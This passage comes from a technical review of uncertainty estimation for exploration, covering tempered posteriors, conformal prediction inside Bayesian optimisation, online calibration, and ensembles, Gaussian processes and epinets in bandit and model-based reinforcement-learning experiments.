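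*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) addresses the overconfidence that a misspecified surrogate can develop as the search concentrates its measurements near the current best point. Its method does not measure calibration. It raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts for less. With Gaussian noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by $\alpha$. In the one-observation example, $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the variance from 0.010 to 0.091 at $x = 0$ and from 0.229 to 0.292 at $x = 0.5$, but only from 0.982 to 0.983 at $x = 2$. Tempering therefore widens the error bars mostly near the data, whereas a constant multiplier widens them everywhere. It encourages the search to measure again around its best point, but does little for an ensemble that is too certain far from that point.

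### Coverage without a correct model

Conformal prediction gives coverage guarantees without assuming that the model is right. In its simplest form, a user fits any model, holds out 19 observations, and computes the absolute error of the model's prediction for each. The interval for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus the 18th smallest error. If the new point comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest is $18/20$, so the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time.

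The guarantee holds for both ensembles and GPs, but only for marginal coverage, and intervals of equal width cannot guide exploration. Dividing each error by the model's standard deviation makes the interval widths proportional to that standard deviation, which again amounts to multiplying it by the same factor at every input.

The rank argument fails when a model chooses the new input. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift, in which the data determine which inputs come next but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Their method weights each observation by how much more likely the search is to choose its input than the original sampling was. To calculate the search's likelihood, the method must refit the search procedure without that observation and with the new point added, using a guessed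 outcome. The prediction set contains every guessed outcome whose error is not too extreme among the weighted errors. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this set has at least the stated coverage for any model and any number of observations.

The drawback is that the prediction sets are wide far from the data. Suppose there are 19 observations, each with weight 1, and the target coverage is 90%. If the new input also has weight 1, it has 5% of the total weight and the set is finite. If the search is three times as likely to pick that input as the original sampling was, the input has weight 3, or 13.6% of the total. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the method cannot rule out any outcome and the set is infinite.

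The theorem also requires known probabilities for both the original and the chosen inputs. Protein designers often have these because they choose how to generate the sequences. Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness, by sampling designs with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{predicted brightness})$. A larger $\lambda$ gives higher predictions but larger uncertainty. They recommend using the sets to choose $\lambda$ rather than to score individual candidates.

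A rule that always takes the top-scoring candidate would almost never have picked any of the earlier inputs, so nearly all the weight falls on the new one and the set is infinite. The guarantee is therefore useful only for searches that choose with some randomness.

### Conformal sets inside a search

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, built weighted conformal sets into a GP search. A conformal set covers noisy outcomes, so it mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty, and a search has to keep the two apart. To separate them, they spread a total probability of $1-\alpha$ evenly over the outcomes in the set and give the remaining $\alpha$ to the other outcomes in proportion to the GP's prediction. They then update the GP on each possible outcome and average the updated posteriors, weighted by those probabilities. The result is a distribution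 over the function itself that can replace the GP posterior in any common acquisition function.

The method also steers the search toward inputs where the coverage guarantee holds, which limits how far new inputs can be from the existing data. Stanton and colleagues admit that the guarantee does not apply to data that a search has collected, so experiments have to show whether the method is useful.

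Those experiments ran a batch UCB search 25 times on each of two functions with 20 inputs. The ordinary GP's intervals had reasonable coverage on a random held-out part of the data, but their coverage at the inputs the search chose varied enormously. The conformal sets' coverage stayed close to the target on both. Yet the best values found were comparable. In a replayed search for compounds that bind a dopamine receptor, the conformal sets again had better coverage, with no loss of efficiency. This is good evidence that coverage at the chosen inputs can be poor without slowing a search, at least when a GP supplies the ranking. The experiments don't completely isolate the effect of coverage, because the conformal search also stayed nearer its data, where prediction is easier.

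Conformal search did better in one setting, on two small problems where the noise varied across inputs but the GP assumed it was constant. There, conformal search found better solutions than two methods designed for varying noise. This is partly because those methods used much of their budget repeating each measurement to estimate the noise.

In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved that suitably weighted conformal intervals have valid coverage for any joint distribution of the data, including data from many rounds of a model choosing its own inputs. Exact weights require a sum over orderings of the data, which quickly becomes infeasible, so in practice they kept only the terms from the last few rounds. The resulting intervals held their target coverage through 10 rounds of protein design with a neural network and 70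 rounds of active learning with a GP's variance, while simpler conformal methods fell below it. Some protein intervals were infinitely wide, but limiting how sharply the search could favour particular inputs made them finite. The searches chose their inputs without using the conformal intervals, so these experiments do not show whether the intervals would improve the choices.

### Correcting after every miss

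Online methods need no weights because they adjust the interval after each outcome. They widen it after a miss, when the outcome falls outside the interval, by moving a threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ is a step size. After a hit, they narrow it by moving the threshold back by $\eta\alpha$. These movements cancel out only if misses happen a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, so the long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of inputs, however the search chose them.

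The guarantee is weak for a short search. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, average coverage after $T$ steps is guaranteed to be at least $0.9 - 21/T$ for a 90% target, which is only 69% after 100 steps. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so a method could satisfy it by giving infinite intervals nine times in ten and empty ones otherwise.

Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov acknowledge in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, the published version of the leave-one-out paper, that calibration is hard to maintain when the data keep changing. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports that recalibrating a GP online reached lower minima on standard test functions, averaged over five runs.

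Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*, let the threshold differ between regions, so that a miss widens the intervals mostly at nearby inputs. This can change which inputs rank as most uncertain, which a single correction cannot do. The long-run miss rate for noisy outcomes comes within a margin of the target, and the margin grows as the correction becomes more local. If the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the bound on misses for the function's own values is twice as large, so a 10% target guarantees at most about 20%, plus twice the margin. In experiments on synthetic and real problems, the localized method found better solutions than earlier conformal searches when the GP's assumptions were wrong. A local correction still learns only from places the search has measured, so if an ensemble's members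 agree about a region the search never reaches, there is no miss there to correct.

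## Experiments in bandits and reinforcement learning

Better calibration helped little in most of the searches above, but those searches could measure any candidate at any time. A reinforcement-learning agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it, so it may need to take dozens of steps in one direction before its first useful observation. Caron and colleagues made their claim about ensembles in this setting.

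### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is the simplest step from optimisation toward reinforcement learning. In each round the agent receives a context describing the current situation, picks one of a few actions and observes only that action's reward. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared approximations to a network's posterior on contextual bandits, some synthetic and some built from real data. Apart from some greedy baselines, every agent used Thompson sampling.

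No method performed best on every problem, but the most robust was one called Neural Linear, a Bayesian last layer in which each action has its own linear regression on the network's features. For each action, the agent draws a noise variance from its posterior and then draws the regression weights given that variance. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward under these draws. The agent updates the regression immediately after each reward but retrains the network only occasionally, then recomputes the features of all past contexts.

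Riquelme and colleagues attribute the robustness to this separation of feature learning from uncertainty estimation. Variational inference and gradient-based samplers learn both together in one slow optimisation, and the agent has to act before it converges. The linear regression is always exact for the current features, but it still has the weaknesses of any Bayesian last layer, such as feature collapse.

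They also tested ensembles of 5 or 10 networks, adding each new observation to each network's training data with probability 0.8 or 1. With probability 1, this is essentially an ordinary deep ensemble that chooses each action using a randomly selected member. Ensembles, dropout and random noise in the weights greatly improved results on some problems but failed on the synthetic problems where exploration was hard. This fits the later theory that the few functions stored in an ensemble may all fail to identify the best option.

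Riquelme and colleagues included linear models with a diagonal covariance to study what a mean-field approximation loses. Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Minimising KL(approximation ‖ posterior) with a diagonal covariance gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The exact variance of the predicted reward is 1.9 for the context $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0.1 for $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The approximation gives 0.19 for both, and rescaling the standard deviations cannot restore the difference.

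### An ensemble trained as a GP

A later method keeps the ensemble's networks but changes how they train. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, treat the $M$ members' functions $g_i$ as defining a GP, whose mean $m(x)$ is the members' average and whose kernel is their covariance,

$$k(x,x') = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \big(g_i(x)-m(x)\big)\big(g_i(x')-m(x')\big),$$

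plus a small constant on the diagonal, because the covariance has rank at most $M-1$. The members train together to maximise the expected log-likelihood of the data minus a multiple of the KL divergence from this GP to a prior GP. Deng and colleagues take the prior's kernel from randomly initialised networks. They compute the divergence at the training inputs and at extra inputs drawn at random from the region of the data.

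The penalty at the extra inputs, which an ordinary ensemble lacks, keeps the members' predictions apart. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 at an input with no data nearby. If the members' predictions have mean 0 and variance 0.01, their divergence from the prior is $\tfrac12(0.01 - 1 - \log 0.01)$, or 1.81 nats. If their variance is 1, the divergence is zero.

On eight noisy points from a sine curve, ordinary ensembles of 50 networks collapsed to a single line when the networks had no hidden layers, and grew more confident as the networks got larger. The ensemble trained as a GP stayed close to the exact GP of an infinitely wide network at each size. Deng and colleagues then used this ensemble in a bandit agent inspired by Thompson sampling. They tested the agent on two problems from Riquelme and colleagues' benchmark: Covertype, where the contexts describe patches of forest, and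 Mushroom, where they describe mushrooms that may be poisonous. The agent earned clearly more cumulative reward than the baselines on both.

That is encouraging but limited support, since it rests on five runs of each problem. Better uncertainty may not explain the whole gain, because the new objective also changes the members' predicted means. On several regression data sets, it matched or improved on the baselines' prediction error as well as their likelihood. The penalty has no effect outside the region from which the extra inputs come. The members can no longer train independently, which removes a practical advantage of ensembles.

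### Disagreement as a reward

As Riquelme and colleagues point out, Thompson sampling never takes an action that has no chance of being optimal, even if the outcome would give valuable information about other actions. Improving the posterior cannot fix this, but rewarding the agent for information can.

*Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) uses an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state. The agent's reward is the disagreement among these predictions, which indicates that it has something to learn. In partly random environments with discrete states, where undirected exploration makes little progress, the method was at least ten times as efficient as strong baselines.

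Caron and colleagues build on this approach with an algorithm that first fits a model of the environment to all the transitions so far (state, action, reward and next state). It then simulates several trajectories of up to 100 steps from the agent's present state, with the current policy choosing the actions and the model sampling the rewards and next states. Each simulated step earns the predicted reward plus a weight times the expected information gain (EIG). The policy trains on these steps, and the agent then uses it to act in the real environment.

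A simpler, reactive agent adds the bonus only to transitions it has already experienced, not to simulated ones, so it learns that a state is informative only after reaching it. Suppose the informative state is five moves to the right and the agent picks among three actions at random. Its chance of reaching that state in the next five moves is $1/3^5$, or 1 in 243. A planning agent can simulate 242 failed attempts without using any real steps.

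Long imagined trajectories need joint predictions across steps. If each action moves the agent by the same unknown amount, and the posterior for that amount has a standard deviation of 1, the agent's position after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 100. Drawing the amount independently at each step gives a standard deviation of only 10, because the errors partly cancel. An ensemble can avoid this by using one member for a whole trajectory. With a GP, the program would have to condition each draw on the earlier draws in the trajectory.

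Caron and colleagues also prove that the information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the bonus eventually stops distorting the task. The theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates on the true dynamics. For a GP with a Matérn kernel matched to the function's smoothness $\alpha$, they give the rate $n^{-1/(2+p/\alpha)}$, where $p$ is the number of state and action variables. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data for three variables and about 740,000 times as much for 35. The theorem does not cover ensembles, whose disagreement also shrinks as their members fit the same data. That disagreement can shrink too early, and a guarantee that the bonus reaches zero does not prevent this.

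### Mountain Car with noise

Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. Caron and colleagues added random noise to the car's motion, which was the same everywhere in one version and larger at high speeds and near the valley floor in the other. They used an ensemble to model the dynamics in both versions.

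They first drove the car at random and tracked three possible bonuses as the ensemble learned. The EIG fell toward zero in almost the same way in both versions. Prediction error and the entropy of the prediction levelled off well above zero, and the entropy stayed higher in the version with uneven noise, although the extra uncertainty there was entirely irreducible. This is a mild form of the noisy TV problem.

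They then let planning agents explore for 1,000 steps with either EIG or predictive entropy as the bonus. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the car reached the top.

| Bonus | Constant noise | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

If the two bonuses were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time with constant noise and 0.2% of the time with state-dependent noise. The successful runs were also faster with EIG. With constant noise, the average return was −424.7 with EIG and −842.3 with entropy. A run that never succeeds scores −1,000, so the reward is apparently −1 per step. That would mean successful runs took about 320 steps on average with EIG and 680 with entropy. A random policy did not solve the task in 10,000 steps, and with constant noise neither reactive agent solved it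 in 1,000.

Under constant noise, entropy and EIG differ only by a constant, so they should rank single steps identically. Caron and colleagues suggest that the gap appears anyway because approximation errors distort the entropy. Each network estimates the noise from data, and its estimate can vary from state to state even when the true noise doesn't. These errors enter the entropy directly but largely cancel in the EIG, which subtracts the members' average entropy.

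The result is good evidence that an ensemble can separate noise from ignorance well enough to guide an agent. But all the agents used ensembles, so it doesn't show whether a GP would have done better.

### Chains with a reward at the far end

Caron and colleagues based their claim on a comparison in a chain of 50 states. The agent starts in the second state and can move left, stay or move right. The first state gives a reward of 0.001, the last gives 1, and the others give none. An agent that only follows rewards tends to settle in the first state.

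The planning agent used a GP, a deep kernel or an ensemble as its model of the environment. The GP and the deep kernel were variational versions with inducing points, so neither gave an exact posterior. With each of the three models, the agent explored better than reactive agents with a bonus for prediction error or for information gain measured after the fact. The GP and the deep kernel did only marginally better than the ensemble.

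A repeat of the test used 100 states, 400 steps and 20 runs. The planning agents again did best, visiting every state in about 150 steps. The chain is described as noisy in the main text but noise-free in the appendix. This matters because without noise, the task doesn't test whether a model can distinguish noise from uncertainty due to limited data.

Both chains demand little of the uncertainty estimate. From the second of 100 states, the agent needs at least 98 moves to reach the end, and it first spends 10 steps collecting data. An ideal explorer would therefore take about 108 steps, and a better model could save only about 40. Random actions would typically take the agent only about 20 states along the chain in 400 steps, so the test distinguishes planned from unplanned exploration very well but leaves little room for one good model to beat another.

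A chain also barely tests how well a model ranks inputs by uncertainty. Visited states are on one side and unvisited states on the other, so any model that becomes less certain beyond the last visited state will send the agent the right way. The scale of the bonus hardly matters either. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, an EIG of 0.01 nats is ten times the reward in the first state, but less than 1% of the 2.30 nats in the one-observation GP example. An ensemble could therefore understate its information gain a hundredfold and the agent would still leave the trap.

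The experiment also did not test the part of the claim about coverage, because Caron and colleagues did not report how often any model's intervals contained the true next state or reward during exploration. Their evidence about coverage is the one-dimensional regression plot discussed with the deep kernels. If the ensemble had good coverage in the chain, its success there is not evidence that exploration can work without good coverage.

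The experiments used ensembles of 5, 7 and 10 networks and found no appreciable improvement from larger ones. The theory of ensemble sampling suggests that the number of networks needed grows with the number of directions worth exploring, and a chain environment has essentially one such direction.

### Mazes

The maze experiments are harder, but they compare agents instead of uncertainty models. In four of them, a point moves through a maze toward a goal. The task has four state variables, two action variables and no reward until the point reaches the goal. Caron and colleagues ran an ordinary agent, one with a reactive EIG bonus, one that planned without a bonus, and one that planned with the EIG bonus. The last generally reached the goal in significantly fewer steps. Its lead was small in the open maze and much larger in the three with walls. Planning without the bonus improved little on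 the ordinary agent, so the gain comes from combining planning with the bonus.

In two further mazes, the agent controls a four-legged robot with 27 state variables and 8 joint torques. Only the agent that planned with the bonus reached the goal in both mazes. Caron and colleagues added a dense reward that encouraged walking, so the agent did not rely on exploration alone. These problems have 35 input variables, compared with two for the chain, and are much closer to those for which people choose an ensemble over a GP. Comparing the models there would have been far more informative than comparing them on the chain.

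### Optimistic planning

Other agents use the error bars themselves when they plan. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, observe that most model-based algorithms separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when they learn the model but ignore the difference when they optimise the policy, which leads to too little exploration. Their remedy is to give the planner imaginary controls. Besides the real action, it chooses where the next state falls within the model's error bars, which can be written as

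$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1,$$

where $\eta$ is the imaginary control and $\beta$ sets the width of the band. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020) credits the method with regret that grows more slowly than time, but describes its experiments as "not entirely convincing".

This kind of argument for low regret needs a calibrated band, meaning one that contains the true dynamics at every state and action. Some choice of $\eta$ then reproduces the true dynamics, so the best optimistic plan's predicted return is at least the best achievable return, as in the argument for the upper confidence bound rule. Suppose a route is usable only if an untried action moves the agent forward by at least 1 unit, and its true effect is exactly 1 unit. The model predicts 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\beta = 2$ the band ends at 0.8 and the planner rules out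 the route. With $\beta = 3$ it ends at 1.1 and the agent tries the route. If an ensemble gave half that standard deviation, $\beta$ would have to be above 5.3 for the agent to try it.

An information bonus requires less of the model. As in the two-armed example, it can make the agent try an action that the band rules out, if the ensemble members disagree about that action. *SOMBRL* (Bhavya, Treven and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bonus, and its agent greedily maximises a weighted sum of the reward and its epistemic uncertainty. The method works with any policy optimiser or planner.

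Recent guarantees still depend on the quality of the Bayesian model. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2026) proves nearly optimal regret for an agent guided by epistemic uncertainty, for a class of sufficiently expressive priors. A standard deep ensemble has no explicit prior to check against this condition. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to reinforcement learning, has guarantees that depend on exact inference. *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Chen and Murphy) shows that following the same procedure with an approximate posterior can be suboptimal.

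Ensembles have an advantage over the usual GP set-up because each member predicts the reward and the next state together, so a member that predicts further travel can also predict a larger reward. Caron and colleagues instead fit a separate GP to the reward and to each state variable, so the errors in those predictions are independent under the model. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* argues that optimism should reflect a belief connecting rewards with states, and therefore models the uncertainty about both jointly. However, Caron and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried GPs that share information between outputs, so this advantage may not matter much on simple tasks.

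### Epinet agents

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* uses epinets, the small add-on networks described earlier, without any model of the environment. The network $f(s,z)$ estimates the total future reward of each action in state $s$, given a random index $z$. At the start of an episode the agent draws one $z$ and then takes the best action under that $z$ until the episode ends. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, training minimises

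$$\Big(f(s,z)_a - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\text{target}}(s',z)_{a'}\Big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $f_{\text{target}}$ is an older copy of the network. The same $z$ appears on both sides, so disagreement about a distant state spreads back to the states that lead to it.

Keeping $z$ fixed for the episode lets an agent reach distant states. In the 50-state chain, suppose that half of the values of $z$ favour moving right in every state. An agent that draws $z$ once per episode then reaches the far end in half of its episodes, while an agent that redraws $z$ at every step has less than one chance in 100 trillion of making the required 48 moves right in a row.

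The experiments compared this agent with versions that used ensembles and other approximations, on bandits and a set of small reinforcement-learning tasks. The settings came from the Neural Testbed, with little further tuning. In both kinds of task, agents with better joint predictions tended to make better decisions, and epinets kept their advantage over large ensembles. The bandits' rewards came from the same kind of random network as the testbed, so the tuned priors suited them. The reinforcement-learning results are stronger evidence because the priors had not been tuned on similar tasks.

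### Changing only the uncertainty model

Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, come closest to isolating the effect of the uncertainty model in a sequential task. A GFlowNet is a network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Their test is a grid with four separate regions of high reward and very little reward between them, so a network that explores badly keeps producing objects from the first region it found. With the same training loss and main network, they compared four versions: no uncertainty model, an ensemble that shared every layer except the last, a standard epinet, and a modified epinet.

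After 100,000 training trajectories on an 8-by-8 grid, both epinets came much closer to the correct distribution than the ensemble and the plain network did. With 16,000 and 32,000 trajectories on slightly easier 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 grids, the modified epinet found all four regions, while the ensemble and the plain network had trouble finding them. On the larger grid, the standard epinet did about as badly as the plain network. On four-dimensional grids, both epinets learned faster and more accurately than the other two.

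The ensemble's failure supports the view that a few output layers on shared features give too little disagreement, but it is weaker evidence about full deep ensembles, whose members share no layers.

The gap between the two epinets is harder to interpret. Both contain a set of fixed random networks. The standard version sums their outputs with random Gaussian weights, and the modified one picks a single network at random. With eight networks whose outputs are of similar size, the weighted sum varies about $\sqrt8$, or 2.8, times as much as a single pick, unless the user rescales it. The modification therefore changes the size of the initial uncertainty as well as its form, and either change could account for the better result on the larger grid.
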